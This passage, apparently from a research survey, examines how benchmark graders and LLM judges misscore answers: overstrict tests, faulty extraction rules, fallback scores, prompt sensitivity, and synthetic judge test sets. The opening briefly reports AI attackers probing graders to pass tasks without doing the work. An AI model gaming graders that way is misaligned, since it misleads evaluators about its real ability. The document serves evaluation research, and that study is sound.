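In a further experiment without an attacker, Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling them or shuffling their rows, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so the other values could be missing. None of Rajan's AI attackers had fooled these five graders, perhaps because attackers look for ways to avoid the work, whereas submitting corrupted outputs directly reveals which values a grader ignores.

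### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

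The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model had often failed. Selecting tasks this way raises the share with faulty graders, just as adversarial filtering raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

Language models often write tests that are too strict. Rajan had a model write new tests to catch the incorrect repairs and ran each test on the developers' correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the correct fix failed 65 (61.9%). One test required a function to decode special characters in web pages, though the function is meant to encode them.

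Reading the tests was a poor way to find these defects. A language-model judge read each test and predicted whether it would catch the incorrect repair. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the correct repair and 16 accepted both repairs. In the run where the tests targeted the right repairs, the judge rated seven of eight weak tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

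A new test should pass on a correct repair and fail on an incorrect one, so the designer has to run it on both. One correct repair may not be enough, because a test can accept the developers' version and reject another valid one. For this reason, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates model-written tests on correct and incorrect repairs by many coding agents.

### How often real responses take these forms

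None of these failure rates is the error in a published score. Xin gives each rewrite to the checker whether or not models ever write answers that way, and makes no estimate of the effect on benchmark results. The effect depends on how often a model uses each form:

share of correct answers rejected = sum over all forms of (share of answers in that form × rejection rate for that form)

Suppose a checker rejects 37% of correct answers followed by stray punctuation and makes no other errors. A model that adds such punctuation to 2% of its correct answers would lose credit for less than 1% of them, while a model that adds it to 60% would lose credit for 22%. The 2% and 60% figures are invented.

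Math-Verify made fewer errors on real responses than in Xin's test. Huang and colleagues found that it rejected about 5% to 12% of correct answers, depending on the dataset. In Xin's test, it rejected 20% of the rewrites with the LaTeX setting and 46% with the plain one. Differences in the program's version or setting may explain part of the gap.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 real responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, which can be much lower. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right and the checker rejects 60 of those along with all 100 wrong answers, then 37.5% of the rejections are mistaken, but the checker has rejected only 6.7% of the correct answers.

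For code, Rajan compared what the tests permit with what models actually submit. On DeepSWE 1.1, a deliberate attack succeeded on 8.0% of tasks. But among 1,344 passing repairs by five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12, or 0.9%, as wrong. Language models made the final judgments and left another 15 cases undecided, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

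## Scoring code that misreads answers: extraction rules, fallback scores and prompt format

The extraction rule has to find the answer in a response before the grader can score it. The scoring code also needs a fallback for when the rule finds no answer. The fallback may count the response as wrong, pick an option at random or assign a fixed score.

Mistakes in scoring code are easy to miss because they usually produce a believable number instead of an error message. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 16,560 bug reports, requests and questions about 57 evaluation programs and attributed 8.3% of them to scoring errors. But people can only report the errors they notice, so this figure is a poor guide to how many published scores are wrong.

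### Format items for extraction rules

Designers can test scoring code without running a model. They write responses that a human reader would find clear and check what the code makes of them. These are the main kinds, with invented examples:

| Format item | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers in one response | "The answer is B. Checking again, the answer is C." | Does the rule keep the first answer, the last or neither? |
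| Retracted answer | "I said Paris, but that was wrong." | Does the code still give credit for "Paris"? |
| Letter inside prose | "I can't tell from the picture." | Does the code take "I" for an option? |
| One label inside another | "INCORRECT" | Does the code find "CORRECT" in it? |
| Local number format | "2.000", meaning two thousand in a French response | Does the code read it as two? |
| Text attached to the answer | "Canberra (source 1)" | Does the code compare the whole string with the key? |
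| JSON in a code fence | Valid structured data between two lines of backticks | Does the code remove the backticks before parsing? |
| Truncated output | Working that stops before the final answer | Does the code take a number from the working? |
| No answer | "The object is a nail", in reply to a yes-or-no question | What does the fallback do? |

When a response contains two answers, no scoring rule is right in every case. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) keeps the last answer, because a model may revise its reasoning, and separately counts responses with conflicting answers. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) accepts a response only if the code extracts exactly one option letter. Either rule is reasonable if the prompt states it.

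Scoring code that keeps the last answer can still pick the wrong option when a model answers first and then explains why the other options are wrong. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for the answer on its own line, and scoring code that ignored that line and kept the last option mentioned anywhere. Models that explained themselves lost marks, and a newly trained model seemed to gain 29.8 percentage points on one test. The gain disappeared when the researchers made the code check the requested line first.

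Code that extracts single-letter answers can misread them because "A" and "I" are also English words. MMLU-Pro has options A to J, and if its code can't find a phrase such as "answer is (C)", it takes the last standalone capital letter in that range, according to Nowak and colleagues. A response that ended "so I would need more information" would count as a choice of option I. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) leaves "I" out of its search, which is safe because its questions only have options A to D. Doing the same in MMLU-Pro would miss some correct answers, because I is one of its options. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) excludes a different false match, the opening "A: Let's think step by step", in which "A" stands for "answer".

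A flaw that a format item exposes may never affect a real score. Ovcharov found that his code would misread a reply that had a remark in parentheses between the word "answer" and the letter. He fixed the code and rescored 32,512 replies from two models, but no result changed because nearly all the replies were a single letter.

### Misreadings that changed results

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. A judge labeled each answer, and the scoring code searched the judge's verdict for "CORRECT" before it searched for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the code counted every wrong answer as right. It reported 190 correct verdicts, ten retractions and no incorrect answers, which gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect initial score on trivia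 questions. The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers, so they knew this was impossible, but a less extreme error might have gone unnoticed.

Their study also found that simply searching responses for the right answer missed many cases of models giving in to the user. If a model gives in and replies that the planet is "not Mars" but Venus, the code finds "Mars" and marks the response correct. When a judge looked for the model's final answer instead, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 points for one model and 24 for the other.

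Misread answers can also look like an experimental effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of whether a wrong hint misleads a model. The code marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. But every response marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, and the code had treated it as part of the answer. With the marker removed, all 800 responses were correct. The hint had made the model add the marker more often but had no effect on its answers.

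Number formats caused a similar false finding about languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. Widely used scoring code for MGSM deletes commas and treats a period as a decimal point, so it would read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and "12,00" (twelve) as 1,200.

GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, and most of that gap came from misread numbers and faulty questions rather than weaker reasoning in French. Reading French numbers correctly raised the French score by about ten points, and correcting mistranslated and ambiguous questions raised it by another 8.4. The remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. After both kinds of correction, it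 scored 91.2%.

The replacement code takes the last number in the response and drops two zeros after a comma or period. This works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. Peter and colleagues warn against using the code for other tasks without revising it.

### Fallback scores

A fallback score can be harmful even when the extraction rule works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic system for improving a judge that rated qualities of software from 1 to 5. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept the version that produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite accidentally replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring code gave every quality the default rating of 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the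 broken instructions as the best.

For example, suppose the reference ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1, while a constant rating of 3 has an average error of 0.5, even though the judge ranks the programs correctly and the constant rating contains no information about them. A default in the middle of the scale is therefore a particularly bad choice when average error is the measure. If the system had treated a missing rating as a failure, it would have rejected the broken instructions.

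Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how fallbacks affect scores on published benchmarks. They ran the official scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks with images on responses from five open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They kept the responses fixed and changed only the fallback, so any difference in score came from the scoring code.

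The table shows how much each official fallback raised scores on five of the benchmarks, compared with counting unreadable responses as wrong. The unreadable share is for the model whose score rose most. No scores changed on MathVision, so its figure is the highest share for any model.

| Benchmark | What happens to an unreadable response | Unreadable | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | The code picks the option with the most similar spelling | 37% | 22.0 points |
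| MMMU | The code picks an option at random | 21% | 8.7 points |
| POPE | The code answers "yes" | 5% | 2.5 points |
| MathVista | A language model looks for the answer first, then the code picks the most similar option | 4% | 1.7 points |
| MathVision | The code counts the response as wrong | 69% | 0 |

The increase depends on two quantities:

increase in score = share of unreadable responses × share of those that the fallback marks correct

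If scoring code picks one of four options at random when it can't read a response, it marks about a quarter of those responses correct. The fallback in MMAD, a benchmark with questions such as whether an industrial part is defective, marked a much larger share correct. It turned "The object is a nail" into "Yes" because of the letters they share. For the model Pixtral, 29% of responses were unreadable, and the fallback marked about 73% of them correct, which added 21.2 points to the model's score.

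Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the MMAD responses that the scoring code could not parse, without showing them the answer key. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of these responses, but the fallback marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong would also have been a mistake, because 17% gave the right answer in words.

The decision to count or exclude unreadable responses can reverse a finding. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared safety scores for models on their own and inside agent programs such as ReAct, which has a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. With Gemini 3 Pro, the scoring code could not read 1.0% of multiple-choice responses without ReAct and 3.4% with it, probably in part because an output limit set too low by mistake cut some of them short. ReAct lowered the model's safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable responses counted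 as failures, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

### First match or last match

Better models follow format instructions more reliably, so fallbacks should matter less for them. Three of the five models that Hasan and Lwowski tested always gave a readable answer on MMAD, so the choice of fallback didn't affect their scores there.

Even a fully readable response can contain several option letters. Hasan and Lwowski also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which repeated the list of options before answering. Of MMAD's 13 scoring scripts, 11 keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. The model scored 78.4% with the last match and 68.9% with the first, even though the fallback never ran. The last match agreed with the stated answer in all 1,666 responses where the model had finished reasoning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, however, keeping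 the last match was the error. The position of the answer depends on how a model writes, so searching for the requested answer line is safer than relying on the first or last letter.

A rule can also be too strict. ScienceQA's code accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and it picks an option at random if it doesn't find the accepted form. Most of the Llama 3.2 11B responses that the code couldn't parse used the parentheses. Accepting both forms raised that model's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved the model from last place to fourth.

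### Why some errors change rankings

Changing only the fallback did not reliably reorder the models. The strongest model stayed in first place, except for one change on MMMU that was well within sampling error. Liu (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about agents in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*.

Liu studied the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests the same models in different agent programs. A general-purpose program scored 13 points lower than one built for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, across nine models and the 41 airline tasks that involve looking up or changing data.

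The gap arose because many of the general program's conversations were never graded. The benchmark grades a conversation only after the agent uses certain tools or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general program often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and the leaderboard recorded a failure. Only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, compared with 98% for the specialized program. When Liu replayed the saved actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations, the general program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with the specialized program. The regrading also reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs among 27 runs.

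Most of this gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, which can take little skill. But accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change, and the agent had made the correct change in 23 of the ungraded conversations.

The two studies fit together better than they first appear to. The order of two models depends on the difference between their scoring errors:

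reported difference = true difference + (error for model A − error for model B)

On MMAD, the fallback added 21.2 points to Pixtral's score and 22.0 to Llama's. These errors are large, but they change the gap between the two models by only 0.8 points. On τ-bench, the missing grades lowered one agent program's score by 13 points and barely changed the other's, although the two programs were about equally accurate.

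The studies also count changes differently. Liu counts every reversed pair among 27 runs, many of which had similar scores on about 41 tasks, so some of the original orderings were probably due to chance. Hasan and Lwowski count only changes among five models that are too large to be due to chance. Liu's correction also changes less by a stricter measure, since it altered which agent program scored highest for only one of the nine models.

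Both papers recommend reporting how many responses the scoring code handled normally. If the score had been labeled "30% accurate, 51% graded", readers would have known not to compare it with the other program's score. This wouldn't catch every fault, because in some cases, such as that of the first and last match, every response was readable. Liu also regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with code that recognized a special type of run by the exact name of its agent. Four files had a closely related name, so the code didn't recognize them and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. It graded every run, but their scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

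### Is the model sensitive to the prompt, or is the scoring?

Researchers have often found that trivial changes to a prompt change a model's score, in some cases by as much as 76 points. The scoring code may cause part of this change, because a new prompt also changes how a model writes its answer, and the code may not be able to read the new form. Researchers have usually concluded from such results that models are unstable.

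*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that, in one layout, the vision model LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.88% when the options were labeled with capital letters and 1.88% when they were labeled with lower-case letters. The scoring code found an answer in only 4.75% of the lower-case responses. About 40% of those answers were correct (1.88 ÷ 4.75), so there is no sign that the model had become worse at the task.

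Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts for each question. They compared conventional scoring with a judge that checked whether each response meant the same thing as the reference answer.

With conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The table shows how well model rankings agreed across prompts, where 1 means every prompt produced the same ranking.

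| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional method was an answer checker that used symbolic algebra, and its rankings were just as stable. This suggests that scoring doesn't have to involve a judge.

The multiple-choice results (the first three rows) are less direct evidence about extraction rules. For those benchmarks, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of extracting an answer from a written response, so the improvement may come from letting the model write an answer. The rankings on GPQA also remained unstable with the judge, perhaps because the questions were very hard for the four small models in that comparison.

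Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA. The wording of the prompt therefore affected whether the model answered correctly on more than a quarter of the questions, although Hua and colleagues regard the agreement as high. Average scores don't show this effect when a new prompt changes about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

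Scoring errors can't explain every effect of format, because some formats do make models perform worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find the answers, so that rigid extraction would not distort the comparison. On a puzzle about the last letters of words, Llama 3 8B scored about 38 points lower in JSON than in plain text, although the code failed to read only 0.15% of the JSON responses. JSON can lower scores by leading a model to answer before it reasons, as GPT-3.5 Turbo always did on this puzzle in its JSON mode. These are old models, and newer ones may handle JSON better.

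### The judge has a prompt too

Evaluators who replace rigid code with a judge also have to write its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether the wording of those instructions matters. They had 25 judges evaluate 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Depending on the item, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, or chose the more relevant passage or the better response.

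Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. One pair of instructions asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" As Lukassen and colleagues did in their padding tests, the researchers subtract the changes of verdict that occur even when the prompt stays the same:

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself

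On coherence, for example, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time the wording was the same, but only 66.8% of the time when it changed, so the effect was −33.2 points. These are the averages over the judges that were consistent enough to measure:

| Task | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | −5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | −4.5 points |
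| More relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

The researchers had decided that an effect of less than two points would not matter in practice. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and after the researchers accounted for this, only the effects on coherence and truth were clearly larger than that. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, because a judge can easily move between neighboring ratings. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the effect shrank to −7.4 points.

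Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their strict reading of verdicts can't have inflated these figures. The rate of unreadable verdicts supports this better than the strictness itself, which Hua and colleagues blame for exaggerated sensitivity. On coherence, at most 0.8% of any judge's verdicts were unreadable, far too few to explain an effect of 18 points. However, nobody independently checked whether the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment, so differences in meaning may account for some of the effect.

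The findings of *JudgeSense* and of Hua and colleagues can both be true. Rigid scoring made models look more sensitive to prompts than they were, and judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. The judge Hua and colleagues used had a reference answer, and deciding whether two answers match is probably easier than rating coherence. They also got nearly the same results on ARC with a second judge, although that check changed the model and not the wording of its instructions. An evaluator who switches to a judge should therefore test a few wordings of its instructions before relying on one.

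### Lenient or strict extraction

Lenient extraction can credit a model with answers it never gave, as MMAD's fallback did. Judges can also be too lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on multiple-choice answers with human labels and found that the judge accepted too many. The study went back to a strict rule, which failed to find an answer in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses because the models nearly always used a format it could read.

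Misread answers can lower a model's score by much more than this. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and compared rule-based scores on 15 tasks with labels from a large language model. People agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those labels. Llama 3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics with free-form answers, 29.0 of them because the code could not find an answer in the response. This problem needs a better extraction rule or a clearer prompt. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions and fell about 18 places in the ranking. The code nearly always found its answer but then failed to match it with the key, so the comparison step needs improvement.

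A strict format can also affect how people build their systems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a linguistics contest whose scoring code compared answers by position, so one missing line could cause the correct answers after it to be marked wrong. Thirty-three teams tried having the model reason step by step, but none of the top six kept this, partly because the extra text made the answers harder to extract. When the organizers applied a more flexible extraction rule to leading models outside the contest, Claude Opus's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

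Another remedy is to restrict what the model can answer, but this may make the test easier. The scoring code for *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, had rejected "the entire limb" because the key contained an underscore, and "2-6" because the model used a longer dash. The designers added a list of permitted answers to these questions. When they ran the models again without the policy text, every score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. They could not tell how much of the increase came from fairer scoring and how much from the models recognizing an answer in the list.

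How strictly the code should enforce format depends on how the output will be used. If another program will read it, a response in the wrong format has failed, however good its content. If the test is about mathematics or medicine, format is irrelevant to the ability being tested, so it makes sense to score format separately.

Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing accuracy under both a strict and a lenient rule. For Pixtral on MMAD, these are 44.4% and 65.6%, so readers can at least see how much the score depends on the scoring code. But the true accuracy doesn't always lie between the two. On PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, code meant to be lenient lowered Llama's score by 19 points, mostly by replacing correct answers it had already extracted with other options. The only way to tell which score is closer to the truth is to read a sample of the responses, which Hasan and Lwowski estimate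 takes about one person-day per benchmark.

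## Test sets for judges written by language models, from 2024

To test a judge before relying on it, an evaluator needs hundreds of pairs of answers and has to know which answer in each pair is worse, and why. Writing them by hand is slow. The designers of LLMBar and RM-Bench had language models do part of the work, and since 2024 several groups have handed over nearly all of it. Most of them use some version of this pipeline:

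1. Take a question with a known correct answer, often from an existing benchmark.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer with one planted error of a chosen kind.
3. Have a model rate how hard the error is to notice, and try again if it is too obvious.
4. Produce further versions of the pair that differ only in style or length.
5. Use a program or another model to check that each version still has the intended verdict.
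6. Have people review some or all of the results.

Planting the error makes the method cheap, because nobody has to be paid to label the pairs. It also lets the designers count a judge's mistakes separately for each kind of error. The method most often goes wrong at this step, because a model may write an error that is too obvious, change something that doesn't matter, or leave the answer correct.

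*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, a benchmark built with an early version of the pipeline. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers in 22 ways, for example by changing a number, using the wrong units or ignoring the requested format. Students compared every damaged answer with the original, because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes made a different change from the one requested, or described an error in its notes without putting it into the answer. The finished set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 altered answers that should get the same score as the original.

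On average, five judge models of the time missed more than half of the damaged answers, including some with plain spelling and grammar errors. They did better when they had a reference answer. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

### Layout changes without a baseline

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues built at the research organization RAND, generates tests for any judge and benchmark. It can edit a response so that the correct verdict reverses, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter. Three other edits change only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, putting extra spaces within lines, or indenting lines. The harness also submits unchanged copies. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them.

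Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of written responses. Persuade contains student essays, which the judges score from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS are safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
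|---|---|---|---|
| None (duplicates) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only, lowest to highest of three edits | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Right verdict reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than changes of wording, but only HarmBench gives much evidence that layout matters. Compared with the duplicates, the average layout score is about 13 points lower on HarmBench, five lower on FORTRESS and five higher on Persuade. The 35% on Persuade is weak support for their conclusion, because the judges did hardly any better on unedited essays. They mostly disagreed with the expected score even before any edits, which isn't surprising when only an exact match on a six-point scale counts.

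Even that sign is weak, because Dev and colleagues used samples of only about ten items to limit cost and manual review. If a judge gets five of ten items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. A better test of layout would use more items and compare each judge's verdicts before and after the edit, so that its disagreements with the answer key cancel out.

### When the generator won't write the violation

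The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, tests how agents respond to harmful requests that take several steps. Here the harness has to edit a whole transcript. One model plans the changes, and another makes them message by message, taking the earlier changes into account. Dev and colleagues produced 16 transcripts meant to violate the scoring rubric and 16 meant to satisfy it.

People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to violate the rubric, but only two of the others. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, which did the editing. Without those corrections, a judge that rightly passed a harmless transcript could have been marked wrong for missing a violation. A safety-trained model is a poor choice for writing the examples of bad behavior that safety evaluations particularly need.

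After the corrections, three of the judges gave the right verdict on 14 of the 16 violations. Claude Opus 4.5 got 11 right. It replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning.

A similar problem may have affected the other safety benchmarks. When Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error instead of checking an edit, GPT-4o-mini checked it, even though it had also written the edit. Human reviewers accepted all of these edits without changes. Still, the results would look the same whether an edit was too mild to reverse the right verdict or a judge missed a real reversal. In FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the reversed items.

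### Four kinds of planted error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out most of the pipeline on a much larger scale. Their method, Conditional Accuracy Profiling (CAP), replaces a judge's single accuracy figure with eight. They built a test set, JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, to measure all eight on the same items.

The questions came from public collections on medicine, law, science, logic, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded short correct answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed answer for each, containing one of four errors. In this invented example, the correct answer is "Boiling stream water for one minute usually kills the germs in it. Above 2,000 metres, boil it for three minutes."

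| Planted error | What GPT-4o does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Adds a plausible but unsupported claim | "Boiling also removes dissolved metals." |
| Logical reversal | Reverses one logical relationship | "Below 2,000 metres, boil it for three minutes." |
| Overclaim | Removes a qualification | "Boiling always kills the germs in it." |
| Omission | Deletes an essential condition | The sentence about altitude is missing. |

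A separate call to GPT-4o rated the error's subtlety from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that only an expert would notice it. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o rewrote the flawed answer, up to three times. This produced 2,092 base items, 523 for each kind of error. Each item comes in a plain version, a polished version with a more formal and authoritative tone, and a padded version in which only the flawed answer is about twice as long. Every judge saw all 6,276 pairs in both orders.

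A CAP profile has eight figures. Four give the judge's accuracy on each kind of error. Three measure whether the judge stays right when the style, length or order changes, and count an item only if the judge is right both before and after the change. The last is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge's stated reason identifies the planted error.

The seven judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The table gives percentages on the full set.

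| Judge | Overall | Fabrications | Omissions | Right with and without padding | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 97 | 86 | 93 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 86 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 91 | 94 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 92 | 92 | 82 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 81 | 95 | 64 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 80 | 94 | 62 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 67 | 95 | 51 | 61 |

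Most judges caught at least 93% of logical reversals and overclaims, though GPT-4o-mini caught 88% of reversals. The judges differed far more on fabricated facts and padding. Padding also affects the overall score, because a third of the pairs have a padded wrong answer.

The judges' reasons were usually sound when their verdicts were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the reasons for 100 correct verdicts from each judge and marked 622 of the 700 as identifying the planted error. A person reviewed 120 of these decisions, agreed with 110 and thought Claude had been too strict in the other ten. The person could see Claude's decisions, which probably raised the agreement.

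A CAP profile depends on the test set as well as the judge. JudgeBench is an existing set of answer pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. On this set, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third for being right in both orders of a pair. Rankings on that measure were otherwise fairly stable across six benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.87.

### Why weaker judges did best on omissions

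Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score but the lowest score on omissions, while GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall score but was among the best on omissions. Across the seven judges, the ranking on omissions is almost the reverse of the ranking on fabricated facts (a correlation of −0.86). However, six of the judges scored between 92% and 95% on omissions and only Sonnet 4.5 scored noticeably lower, so much of this reversal comes from small differences.

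Li and colleagues don't give a cause, but a preference for longer answers would fit their figures. Deleting a condition usually makes the flawed answer shorter, so a judge that favors length can choose correctly without detecting the omission. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama all did well on omissions, and they were the three worst judges when the wrong answer was padded. Sonnet 4.5 did best on padding and worst on omissions.

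If this is right, the omission items contain a length cue that explains part of the weaker judges' success. Designers could test this by replacing each deleted condition with a harmless sentence of the same length.

Results differed on a smaller, harder set, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. On the set's 30 omission items, Llama scored 56.7% and GPT-4o-mini 51.7%, while the other five judges scored between 33% and 38%. Guessing would score 50%, so the top two judges may have spotted very little. The others usually chose the answer with the omission, perhaps because they noticed the flaw in the correct answer and considered it worse than a missing condition. A preference for length is a less natural explanation, since the flawed answer had gained extra statements.

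Thirty items are too few for a firm conclusion, and the uncertainty ranges for Llama (42% to 72%) and Sonnet 4.5 (23% to 52%) overlap. Still, a high overall score doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a missing condition. Someone choosing a judge for medical or legal answers should test separately whether it notices omissions, because a missing exception can make such an answer dangerous.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

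JUDGEREVA tests for errors and cues that its designers chose in advance. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for cues that nobody has thought of. The search uses a target judge and a stronger model, called the teacher, and starts from a list of seven known biases:

1. The teacher rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to exploit a bias from the list, keeping the answer wrong.
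2. The target judge chooses between the answers and explains each choice.
3. Where it chose wrongly, the judge explains its mistaken reasoning in more depth, which tends to reveal more about why it erred.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges any that are similar.
5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, to exploit each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

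Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven fairly small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each, including preferences for new or unusual information and for text that exactly matches the source. Rewriting the answers raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The largest rise was in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest errors before the rewriting.

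The number of biases overstates how many separate weaknesses the search found. Any rise in the error rate is enough to confirm a bias. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" counted because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The same model's list also includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

Length may also explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues allow. On RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, the rewritten answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting them back to the original length lowered the rate to 27.9%, which removed most of the increase. Lai and colleagues take the remaining three points as evidence that length isn't the main cause. The test is ambiguous because cutting an answer short also removes some of the biased content and may make the answer visibly incomplete.

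Training experiments provide better evidence that the biases are real. Lai and colleagues trained two models on preference data in which the teacher had rewritten answers to exploit the biases. The models' error rates on RewardBench fell by about one percentage point, while training on the original data raised them.

### JudgeBench-Pro

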